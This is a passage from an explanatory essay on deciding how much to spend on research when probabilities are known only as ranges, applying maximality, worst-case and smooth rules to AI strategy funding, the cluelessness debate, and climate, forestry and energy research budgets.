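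His examples show how low-footprint work could do harm, but not how much harm to expect. As with AI safety work, the dispute depends on whether any reasonable probability distribution makes the expected harm outweigh the expected benefit.

### Whether learning is different for impartial aims

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, opened a competition for responses to DiGiovanni's argument. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited entrants to dispute one of his premises, dispute the step from the premises to the conclusion, or say what an impartial altruist who accepts the conclusion should do. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report that it drew 76 essays. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who directs grants at the funder Macroscopic Ventures. They gave prizes to three essays but withheld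 a larger prize of up to $50,000 because none had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is only weak evidence against the essays, since DiGiovanni wrote the argument and the other two judges had already written about the same problem.

The comment *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* gives the most direct defence of research. It argues that learning has broadly the same structure in every domain. Learning can go wrong anywhere, but people can still find some mixture of study, rest and other low-impact activities that is better than doing nothing. The comment concedes that knowledge has costs and that evidence can widen a probability range, but sees no reason why impartial aims should be an exception. It also asks whether an AI that wanted only to fill the universe with paperclips would be just as clueless.

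DiGiovanni applies his conclusion to "any very far-reaching value system", so he would presumably say yes. More side effects count when the aim is impartial. A doctor who reads about a new treatment to help a patient can ignore how that reading affects the next million years, but an impartial altruist can't ignore such effects. In the funder's case, a narrower aim means a smaller k, and both rules require free research once k is below 2. The comment is right that the problem doesn't come from learning itself, but this doesn't show that the side effects are small.

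*The Learning Trap* (2026), an essay that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote for the competition, uses simulations to compare ways of acting on a range. In the first, an agent can repeatedly try any of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or take a safe option worth 0. Each trial gives noisy feedback. Over 500 steps, an agent with a single prior earned about 661 on average. An agent with a range, which chose at random among the options that maximality permits, earned about 670. Another agent with the same range took the safe option unless a project was clearly better. It never tried a project in 300 runs, so its range never narrowed.

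DiGiovanni replied that he never recommended inaction as a default. The essay acknowledges that the result depends on feedback. In a second simulation, with a single choice and no feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

A third model compares exploring with staying put. A familiar area yields 1 per step for T steps. With probability p, an unfamiliar area yields 2 per step, but otherwise the first visit costs c and the agent goes back to the familiar area. Exploring is better when

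p > (c + 1) / (T + c + 1)

If c is 50, the threshold is 0.84 for 10 steps, 0.34 for 100 and 0.09 for 500. With 500 steps, an agent whose range for p is 0.15 to 0.9 should explore, because the whole range is above the threshold. Maximality requires this even if the agent has no single estimate of p.

DiGiovanni objects that nobody knows how long the horizon is. If it could be anything from 100 to 500 steps, staying put is better under some distributions and exploring is better under others. This is also true with 500 steps if the harm could be as large as 200, because the threshold then rises to 0.29. DiGiovanni adds that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all the ones that could reverse the sign of an action's effects. Still, in the model, a policy of learning can be clearly better even when nobody can rank the individual actions, provided that the possible harm from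 learning is limited and there is enough time to use what one learns.

### Ranking options by degree

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that maximality favours one option over another only when it is better under every distribution. He imagines a group of beings facing lifelong torture, and an action that might prevent all of the torture or might instead prolong it by a nanosecond. Maximality doesn't favour the action over doing nothing, because the action does very slight harm under one distribution. Vinding argues that justification should come in degrees, so that one option can be better supported than another without meeting maximality's condition.

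Aldred and Tremlett include Clifton's description of the formula that Vinding offers as an example. It takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and divides the difference by the sum of the two half-widths:

degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

If one option is better under every distribution, Vinding counts it as fully favoured and doesn't use the formula. For the funder, free research with the side effect is worth between 1 and 11, and funding now is worth between −2 and 6. The formula gives a degree of (6 − 2) / (5 + 4), or about 0.44, in favour of research. If the side effect ranged from −30 to +30, the degree would fall to 0.11, still in favour of research.

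Clifton mainly worries that the ends of real ranges are too vague for such a calculation. If a side effect is between −30 and +30, lowering the bottom end below −38 makes funding now the favoured option. Someone unsure whether the worst case is −30 or −40 therefore can't tell which option the formula favours. Ranking options by their midpoints also gives the same order as the weighted rule with equal weights, so Vinding has to justify those weights. He suggests that any point other than the midpoint would be biased towards optimism or pessimism.

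Clifton also objects that the formula violates independence. In Vinding's example, option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four distributions, and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2, so A has the higher midpoint. Suppose unrelated events, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the same distributions, will happen whichever option the person chooses. Including them makes A worth 0, −2, 0 and 0 and B worth −1, −1, 1 and −1, so B now has the higher midpoint. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, but it means an altruist could reverse a ranking by counting consequences that the choice doesn't affect.

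Degrees of justification could support any kind of project, but Vinding also argues for research specifically. He thinks newly discovered considerations have more often reversed the case for particular large projects than the case for improving estimates and saving resources. If so, those reversals are a reason to look for further considerations. DiGiovanni answers that any real capacity-building strategy probably has large unintended effects too. Vinding's claim is plausible, but it rests on his impression of past cases, not a systematic count, and the case for research may have been reversed less often because fewer people have looked for considerations that would reverse it.

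Elliott Thornley won first prize for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026). Thornley accepts that probabilities can be ranges but adds randomised options. In one example, an altruist can save 100 lives if a claim is true, save 100 if it is false, or save one for certain. If the claim's probability could be almost anything, tossing a coin to choose between the two bets is better than the certain option under every distribution, although neither bet alone is. A coin toss ruled out the funder's most expensive research in a similar way. Thornley concludes that some actions are better than others even for a clueless altruist, who should choose an action that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. This standard is slightly stricter than E-admissibility.

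This advice doesn't settle whether the funder should do research. Free research is uniquely best if p is 0.5 and x is 0, while funding now is uniquely best if p is 0.8 and x is −3. Thornley suggests breaking such ties with the probabilities a person would give if forced to name a number. Clifton calls being best under a single distribution "a very thin form of support", since the same action may be terrible under another. Thornley had also proposed ruling out an action, such as a $5 donation, by comparing it with slight variants like $4.99 and $5.01, but conceded in the comments that this test doesn't work.

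### Treating unawareness as a limit on thinking

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that people often overlook a consideration because they haven't worked out what they already know, not because they lack facts. Let v be a person's current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the expected squared change in that estimate if they went on thinking indefinitely. If they can't predict which way the estimate will move, then

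chance that the sign changes ≤ 1 / (1 + v² / R)

For example, if v is 2, the limit is 0.5 when R is 4, 0.2 when R is 1, and about 0.06 when R is 0.25. West would estimate R from how much earlier considerations changed the estimate, assuming that people tend to think of the most important ones first. The chess program Stockfish similarly searches longer when its top-ranked move keeps changing.

This could help a research team decide when to stop thinking, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni. Like Lewis's appeal to resilience, it assumes a single starting estimate. It also covers only what further thought would reveal, and West accepts that the resulting best guess about the long-run future may be quite bad. Nor does a small R reduce the side effects of publishing. One commenter added that chess programs can rely on their rules of thumb because they have been trained on a huge number of games,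 and that nobody has comparable experience of improving the long-run future.

In an essay, Toby Crisford proposes ignoring unawareness on pragmatic grounds. He would start by assuming that any two actions usually differ only modestly in value, by about as much as the range of experiences one individual might have. Speculative arguments for enormous effects would then hardly change the estimate, while well-measured effects, such as lives saved by malaria nets, would change it a lot. A funder who made this assumption could disregard most side effects of research, but would also lose much of the reason to fund AI strategy research, because its expected benefits depend on equally speculative claims about the long-run future.

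Crisford also has an argument that applies to learning in general. A gambler has drawn 99 red balls from a box of 100 and has to bet on the colour of the last. If every arrangement of colours was equally likely at the start, the first 99 draws are no help in predicting the last one. If simple patterns are more likely, the last ball is almost certainly red. Crisford thinks the gambler may act as if patterns are likely, because only then can evidence improve the bet. If there is no pattern, the gambler is no worse off, since either colour is then an even bet. Research with side effects is different, because it may do harm even if the funder learns nothing from it. DiGiovanni makes the same point about wagers in general, which work only if the possibilities set aside have an expected effect of zero rather than an indeterminate one.

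*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* calls it "wildly premature to close the door on further inquiry" by treating cluelessness as settled. DiGiovanni still supports further inquiry, and says which kinds of inquiry into his own argument he expects to have the highest value of information. He can consistently recommend this inquiry if he has some doubt about the argument, or if his reason for it comes from values other than impartial altruism. A funder could defend some AI strategy research on the same grounds.

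### Bracketing the effects that nobody can weigh

Clifton suggests a way to choose without weighing every effect. Suppose a donor can't tell whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better overall than keeping the money. The gift saves lives in the near term, which is a reason to make it. The donor has no idea whether the remaining effects, such as those on the risk of human extinction, are good or bad on balance, so they provide no reason either way. The only reason left is the one in favor of giving. Clifton calls this "bracketing" the other effects, which means leaving them out of the decision without assuming that they cancel out.

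If the funder brackets the side effect, research is worth between 2 and 6 more than funding now, and both rules again require it at any cost below 2. DiGiovanni objects that there are many ways to group effects, and that different groupings favour different actions. The donor could instead focus on a possible future with an enormous number of happy lives and bracket everything else, including the lives the nets save. The gift might make that future less likely by raising the risk of extinction.

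The funder has the same problem. Suppose the side effect has two parts, a certain loss of 0.5 in staff time and other effects worth between −2.5 and +3.5. If the funder brackets both parts, the value of the information favours research. But the funder could instead count the loss of staff time and bracket everything else, including the value of the information, because those effects together are worth between −0.5 and +9.5 and their sign is indeterminate. The only consideration left would then be the loss of 0.5, which counts against the study.

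One way to avoid this is to find a grouping with a moral justification. A joint second-place essay by an entrant called Impartial Partially groups effects by person. In its "bottom-up" version, the decision-maker asks which option is better for each individual, ignores individuals for whom the answer is unclear, and combines the remaining answers. In the "top-down" version, the decision-maker looks for the largest group of people for whom the combined effect is clear. Mogensen objects that the result may depend on how one identifies people who will exist only if the decision goes a certain way. DiGiovanni prefers the bottom-up version but doubts that it will guide action, since a donation to prevent malaria is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

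Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, calls this kind of bracketing ad hoc. Even if a justified grouping exists, it may not help AI strategy research. The clearest effects of malaria nets are on people alive now, so those effects still count after bracketing. The main benefits of AI strategy research are supposed to come from its influence on the long-run future, and those are the effects bracketing is most likely to exclude. DiGiovanni thinks that if bracketing guides action at all, it favours near-term welfare.

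### How large the side effects are

Buhler also asks how vague a person's understanding must be before comparison becomes impossible. In his story, a train stops at a series of stations, each presenting a choice less certain than the last. The first choice is whether to press a button guaranteed to cause human extinction. Later choices include whether to stop an AI from trying to kill everyone and whether to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary, but they disagree about where that happens.

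Side effects become more important as the argument is taken further. Preventing an attack that humanity would probably survive might leave people less prepared for the next one. A campaign about nuclear risk might divert attention from AI, or make the United States more suspicious of Russia. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, DiGiovanni accepts that he could compare actions in an imaginary case about people trapped in a box, but says he can't think of a real case like it.

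Research projects could form a similar series. First, a person works through a question alone and tells nobody. Next, a foundation commissions a private study to decide on a single grant. It then publishes a report for other funders, and finally runs a campaign based on the report. The possible side effects grow at each step, but so do the possible benefits, as more people use the findings.

Both rules require the funder to get free, perfect information as long as its side effect can't be worse than −2. Private research is more likely to meet this condition, though DiGiovanni would deny that it does once all long-run effects are counted. Neither he nor his critics have measured the side effects of any actual study. Researchers could look for some of them, for example by checking whether past reports changed what companies built or delayed other grants. These checks would cover only effects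 that have already appeared, so they could narrow the range for the next few years but not for the very long run.

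## Setting a research budget with a range of probabilities

A funder that expects a study's side effects to be small, or has added an allowance for them to its cost, can follow six steps to decide whether to buy it:

1. List the decisions that the research could change, with the options and payoffs for each.
2. Write down the credal set, with a reason for each end of every range.
3. Choose a decision rule before calculating any results.
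4. For each project, calculate the envelope and the value under the chosen rule.
5. Compare both with the project's cost, and compare projects with each other under one distribution at a time.
6. Find the assumptions that would reverse the verdict if they changed.

### Before the calculation

The first step can rule out some research. If a foundation has already signed the grant agreement, even a perfect test of the programme is worth nothing for that decision. If several decisions depend on the same unknown, the value of research on it adds up across them. A test that showed whether three identical programmes would all help or all backfire would be worth between 6 and 15, compared with 2 to 5 for one programme. The study that is right 80% of the time would be worth between 0 and 9, and its lower end would stay at 0 however many such decisions it informed.

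For the second step, the funder might record that one adviser puts the programme's chance of helping at 0.4 and another at 0.8. It might add that it found no flaw in either adviser's reasoning, so it also allows every probability in between. Bigger models have several disputed inputs. Three inputs define the credal set in Iskandar's chemotherapy model. As a separate check, he varied a fourth, the correlation between the drug's benefits and its harms, from −0.4 to 0.4. A funder could do the same with any input it can't tie to a particular source.

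A funder that writes down its range and its rule in advance can't adjust them later to favour a project it likes. The choice of rule can greatly affect the decision. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 models of the climate and the economy. A rule that avoids regret led to faster emissions cuts and a stricter limit on warming than maximising expected utility averaged over the models. An analyst who chose the rule after seeing both results would in effect be choosing the climate policy.

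### Two projects

Suppose the funder can buy the 80% study for 1 or a perfect test of the programme for 1.5. The study is worth between 0 and 3 across the range, or between −1 and 2 after subtracting its cost. The test is worth between 2 and 5, or between 0.5 and 3.5 after its cost.

| Rule | Choice without research | 80% study at 1 | Perfect test at 1.5 | If both are on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
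| Single guess of 0.6 | Fund | Buy (net gain 1) | Buy (net gain 2.5) | Perfect test |
| Worst-case rule | Do not fund | Buy (net gain 1) | Buy (net gain 2.5) | Perfect test |
| Maximality | Either | Permitted, but so is funding now | Required | Perfect test |

The first two rows have the same net gains, but for opposite reasons. A funder with a single guess of 0.6 would support the programme anyway, so research helps only if it stops a harmful grant. A worst-case funder would decline, so research helps only if it shows that the programme is worth supporting. The figures match because 0.6 and 0.4 are equally far from 0.5, and they would differ if either number changed.

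Iskandar suggests reporting two figures alongside a value calculated from a single distribution. The first is how far the top of the envelope lies above that value, which is the value an analyst might be missing. The second is how far the bottom lies below it, which is the part of the value that some distributions don't support. With a guess of 0.6, the perfect test is worth 4, but across the range it could be worth as much as 5 or as little as 2, so the two figures are 1 and 2. The study is worth 2 but could be worth nothing, so its second figure is 2.

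Before costs, the test is worth 2 more than the study at every probability from 0.4 to 0.8. It costs only 0.5 more, so it is better by 1.5 under every distribution over that range. The funder can therefore be sure that the test is the better project without knowing what either is worth, even though their ranges of net value overlap (−1 to 2 for the study and 0.5 to 3.5 for the test).

The funder should make this direct comparison even if it also uses a rule that values each project separately. For example, a rule that measures regret in each situation only against the options available in that situation gives both projects the same value before costs, so it would favour the cheaper study.

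Buying both projects doesn't help at these prices. The funder could run the study first and pay for the test only after one of the study's two results. Compared with knowing the answer for free, that plan would lose between 1.88 and 3.62 in fees and mistakes, depending on which result led to the test and on the true probability. Buying the test alone would cost 1.5.

If the funder has only 1 to spend, it can't afford the test and has to decide whether to fund the study without the test. The rules then give different answers, and the funder needs to know why.

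### What would change the verdict

The study is worth more than 1 when the probability that the programme helps is between 0.3 and 0.7. The perfect test is worth more than 1.5 when that probability is between 0.15 and 0.85. These break-even points don't depend on the funder's range, so the funder can calculate them first and then check whether its evidence rules out every probability outside the relevant interval.

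Maximality would still require the test if the range ran from 0.2 to 0.84, so the funder doesn't need to defend 0.4 and 0.8 exactly to justify the test. But maximality requires the study only if the funder can bring the top of its range below 0.7. Under the worst-case rule, the funder buys the study if the bottom of the range is above 0.3, however high the top is, as long as the range includes 0.5. Two colleagues who use different rules should therefore spend their time on different arguments. The one using maximality should examine why the programme might be almost sure to help, and the one using the worst-case rule should examine why it might be very likely to backfire.

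The payoffs need the same check. Let G be the gain if the programme helps and L the loss if it backfires, both of which have been 10 so far. Without research, the funder's expected shortfall is L(1 − p) if it funds the programme and Gp if it doesn't. The lowest value of the perfect test across the range is therefore the smaller of 0.4G and 0.2L, which is more than 1.5 if G is above 3.75 and L is above 7.5. This makes the verdict more sensitive to the loss than to the gain. If L fell to 7, maximality would no longer require the test, whereas G could fall by more than half without changing the verdict.

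Waiting can also reduce returns, and funders can easily overlook this loss because it doesn't appear as an expense. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2024) includes it in a model of a fixed research and development budget. A decision-maker chooses projects over two years to maximise the worst-case expected return, and can learn a project's return and cost only by investing in it. Projects that start in the second year yield only a fraction of their return.

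Suppose the funder loses a tenth of the programme's benefit by waiting for the perfect test. Buying the test is then worth 9p − 1.5, which is 5.7 at p = 0.8, compared with 6 for funding now, so maximality no longer requires the test. This is true whenever the delay reduces the benefit by more than 6.25%. A worst-case funder would still buy the test unless the delay reduced the benefit by more than 62.5%, because its alternative is not to fund the programme. If AI is changing quickly enough for a year's delay to matter, the timing of a study could affect whether to buy it more than its price does.

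### Learning only which probability is right

The study and the test both provide evidence about whether this programme will help. Other research, such as a review of the two advisers' reasoning or a count of how often comparable programmes backfired, can only settle which probability is right. Even if it showed for certain that the right figure was 0.8, the programme would still have a 20% chance of doing harm.

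Suppose the research will show whether the right figure is 0.4 or 0.8. The funder would then support the programme if it is 0.8 and decline if it is 0.4.

| Rule | Learning whether the programme helps | Learning whether the probability is 0.4 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Worth 4 | Worth 0 |
| Maximality | Required below 2, permitted up to 6 | Never required at a positive cost, permitted up to 2 |
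| Equal weights, no ambiguity aversion | Worth 4 | Worth 1 |
| Smooth rule with equal weights | Worth about 5.25 | Worth about 1.7 |

A funder that judges options by their worst case pays nothing for the review because it might still decline the programme afterwards. Maximality never requires a funder to buy the review because, if the answer is 0.8, the funder will have paid to learn that it should choose an option it was already permitted to choose.

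With equal weights on the two figures and no ambiguity aversion, funding now is worth 2. After the review, the funder expects 6 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 3, so the review is worth 1. Under the smooth rule with φ(v) = −exp(−v/4), waiting for the review is equivalent to a guaranteed 1.97 and funding now to a guaranteed 0.265, so the review is worth about 1.7. The review is worth more to an ambiguity-averse funder because it protects them from supporting the programme when the lower figure is right.

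The value of the review ranges from 0 to 1.5, depending on how much weight someone gives each probability. It is 0 for someone certain that 0.4 is right, and also for someone certain that 0.8 is right. It is highest for someone who puts three quarters of the weight on 0.4 and the rest on 0.8, which makes the overall probability 0.5.

Expert surveys, forecasting projects and much research on how to combine forecasts mostly provide this second kind of information. Learning whether the programme helps is always at least as valuable as learning the probability, since someone who knows the outcome can choose correctly whatever the probability was. The table therefore gives a funder a reason to ask whether the same money could buy direct evidence about the programme. A perfect test of a programme to make advanced AI safer may not exist, though, while a review of two advisers' arguments is easy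 to commission. A funder that has both options can compare them as it compared the study and the test.

*Ambiguity, value of information and forest rotation decision under storm risk* (Loisel, Brunette and Couture, 2023) models an owner deciding how old to let one hectare of beech trees grow before cutting them. Older trees bring in more money, but the longer they stand, the greater the chance that a storm will damage them. Storms now hit once every 55 years on average, and the model uses once every 47 or 23 years for two climate change scenarios. An owner who knew the rate would plan to cut at 79, 78.5 or 76 years, respectively. An owner who doesn't know the rate and uses the smooth rule plans to cut at 78.

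Finding out which storm rate is right is worth little because it changes the plan by three years at most. Loisel and colleagues measure its value as the amount the owner would pay to be certain of today's storm rate instead of facing an uncertain one. Today's rate is the best result the owner could hope for, so this amount is more than the owner should pay for research before knowing what it will find, and even this amount is low. Experts may also disagree about the storm rate within each scenario, but settling that disagreement is worth almost nothing because the cutting age stays at 78. The published version, by Loisel, Brunette and Couture (2025), reaches the same conclusions about both kinds of disagreement.

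The forest model gives a usable answer because timber income is easy to measure and published climate scenarios supply the range of storm rates. The research is worth little because even at the most pessimistic rate in that range, the best plan is to cut only slightly earlier. If a plausible storm rate made it better not to plant beech at all, the same kind of research could be worth much more. Loisel and colleagues also suggest that owners might pay more to learn how much damage a storm would do than how likely one is.

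People pay for this kind of information in experiments, though not always as the theory predicts. *The value of information under ambiguity* studies farmers and agricultural students who must decide whether to spray a crop without knowing the probability of a pest attack. Its theory, which uses the weighted rule, predicts that ambiguity-averse farmers will value information that reduces the ambiguity. On average, participants valued it at between €0.9 and €3.3 per hectare, depending on how informative it was. In a forestry experiment, *Decisions under ambiguities and value of information* (Brunette, Couture and Loisel, 2025) also found a positive value for removing one source of ambiguity, but that value did not differ significantly for more ambiguity-averse participants. By contrast, the smooth rule predicts an increase from 1 to 1.7 for the funder. The experiment doesn't refute the rule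 as advice, but it suggests that a funder shouldn't assume that its aversion to ambiguity justifies a higher research budget.

### Dividing an energy research budget

Finding out which model is right is worth more when the models recommend very different actions. *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2023), for example, considers how a government might divide its research spending among nuclear power, solar power, electricity from biomass, liquid biofuels, and carbon capture and storage. Each technology can receive low, medium or high funding, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios.

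Their credal set combines probability distributions from three research teams with three economic models. Each team asked experts how research spending would affect the cost and efficiency of the technologies, and the teams arrived at different distributions. The models give different estimates of the damage from a given amount of warming. Pairing each team's distributions with each model gives nine sets of beliefs. Under each set, Kanyako and colleagues calculate a portfolio's expected total cost by adding the cost of cutting emissions, the damage from climate change, and four times the research spending, to allow for what the money could have done elsewhere.

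They then discard a portfolio if another single portfolio is at least as good under all nine sets of beliefs and better under at least one. This rule is a slightly stricter version of maximality. *Robust portfolio decision analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) developed the method it comes from for the same kind of problem. With a carbon tax of $125 per tonne, 16 of the 243 portfolios survive. With a $50 tax, 37 survive, and with no climate policy, 56 do. Fewer survive under a strict policy because it limits warming, and the three damage models' estimates differ less when there is less warming.

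Under the $125 tax, all 16 surviving portfolios give high funding to solar power and electricity from biomass, so a government could set those two budgets without deciding which experts or which damage model to trust. The nuclear budget does depend on the damage model. DICE favours high funding of about $178 million a year under almost any weighting of the expert teams, while PAGE and FUND favour medium funding of about $19 million. The models differ most under this tax because it keeps warming below 2.5°C. At those temperatures, DICE still predicts substantial losses from further warming, FUND predicts a net benefit from better harvests and lower heating bills, and PAGE assumes that people can adapt to most of the economic effects.

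Research into the damage from moderate warming could therefore change the nuclear budget by about $159 million a year. The disagreements about biofuels and carbon capture come mainly from the expert teams, so better damage models would help less with those budgets. A funder could use the same procedure to find out which disagreements affect its decision before paying to resolve any.

Kanyako and colleagues also show how much the choice of rule matters after the clearly inferior portfolios are removed. Averaging the nine sets of beliefs equally selects one portfolio, the worst-case rule selects a second, and minimax regret selects a third. All three are among the 16 remaining portfolios, and several of the others aren't selected by any of the rules tested. A government that doesn't want to commit to a rule can choose among the 16 on other grounds, such as public opposition to nuclear power.

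The credal set is the weak point, because the experts' forecasts date from 2008 to 2014 and some technologies have already done better than the experts expected. Recent forecasts of this kind have tended to underestimate progress in solar power and overestimate it in nuclear. If all three teams share such an error, a portfolio that is robust across the nine sets of beliefs might still be a poor choice. The analysis also leaves out wind power, and Kanyako and colleagues accept that adding it could weaken the case for high solar funding. A funder of AI research faces the same difficulty on a shorter timescale, because an expert survey or a test of AI models can be out of date within months.

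### Robust decision making and AI policy

Researchers at RAND developed a different approach, called robust decision making, that does not depend on finding the right probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a way to choose among plans when the future is hard to predict. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a best forecast. They use a computer model to test the plan under many different sets of assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it to do better under those conditions.

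Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the search for predictions "can prove counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" on problems like climate change. A funder who agreed would spend less on settling probabilities and more on finding plans that don't depend on them. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine the principle behind this approach in *Tough enough?* The principle, robust satisficing, favours an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures over one that does best in expectation.

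Robust decision making can show where a plan fails without anyone agreeing on a probability. Applied to buying the 80% study for 1, it would show that the purchase isn't worthwhile when the programme's chance of helping is above 0.7. Analysts often also report the share of scenarios in which a plan succeeds, but that share depends on which scenarios they include. If the funder counts a plan as acceptable when it is worth at least 0, funding the programme is acceptable in three quarters of evenly spaced scenarios between 0.4 and 0.8. If the range starts at 0.2 instead, funding is acceptable in only half. Buying the perfect test is acceptable in every scenario in both ranges, so that result holds however the analyst chooses scenarios within the wider range.

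Sytsma (2025) applies the method to AI in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, a RAND report on how governments should use incentives to influence automation if they want economic growth without a large rise in inequality. His model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks that people do, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. He tests 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of scenarios that vary the rate of automation, the improvement in productivity, and how far different tasks depend on each other. He scores each package by the growth in income and inequality, by its regret compared with the best package, and by how often it achieves a given goal.

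All of the best-performing packages include strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. Like high funding for solar power in the energy study, this is a usable answer, because policymakers who disagree about the goal can still agree on it. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depends mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads through the economy on its own. Very fast growth requires more specific technological conditions and policies. How often a package succeeds therefore depends on how many of Sytsma's scenarios have those conditions, and a reader who considers different scenarios plausible could get a different figure.

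Sytsma's two factors are worth researching because they could change the recommendation, but the method doesn't estimate how much studying them is worth. The regrets it produces can supply most of what that estimate requires. If D(a, s) is the regret of package a in scenario s, the value of perfect information under a distribution P is minₐ Σₛ P(s) D(a, s), the formula that gave the funder its envelope. An analyst who specified which distributions over the scenarios are reasonable could calculate the same kind of envelope from existing results, without running the economic model again. Specifying those distributions requires the kind of judgement that robust decision making was meant to avoid, but it is needed only to estimate the value of the research.

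Sytsma's model covers economic policy in broad terms. The post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using the same method for more specific plans, such as what a think tank should do if China blockades Taiwan. Its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance and suggests building a shared model that organisations could adapt. The author also warns that organisations using the same model could all be unprepared for whatever it left out.

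The post also recommends signposts, which are events that an organisation agrees to watch for and that trigger a change of plan. They can partly replace research. Suppose the funder supports the programme now, and a free and reliable signpost will reveal any backfire halfway through, in time to prevent half of the harm. Supporting the programme is then worth 10p − 5(1 − p), which is at least 1 throughout the funder's range, so it is better than declining under every distribution. Buying the perfect test for 1.5 is still better than relying on the signpost if p is below 0.7, but worse if p is above 0.7, so maximality no longer requires the test. A worst-case funder would still buy it, but would pay at most 3 instead of 4.

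These figures assume that the signpost appears early enough. The post warns that when governments or companies keep information secret, a signpost may appear only when it is already time to act. If the funder discovered a backfire only after all the harm had occurred, watching for it would be worth nothing, and the case for buying the test first would be as strong as before.
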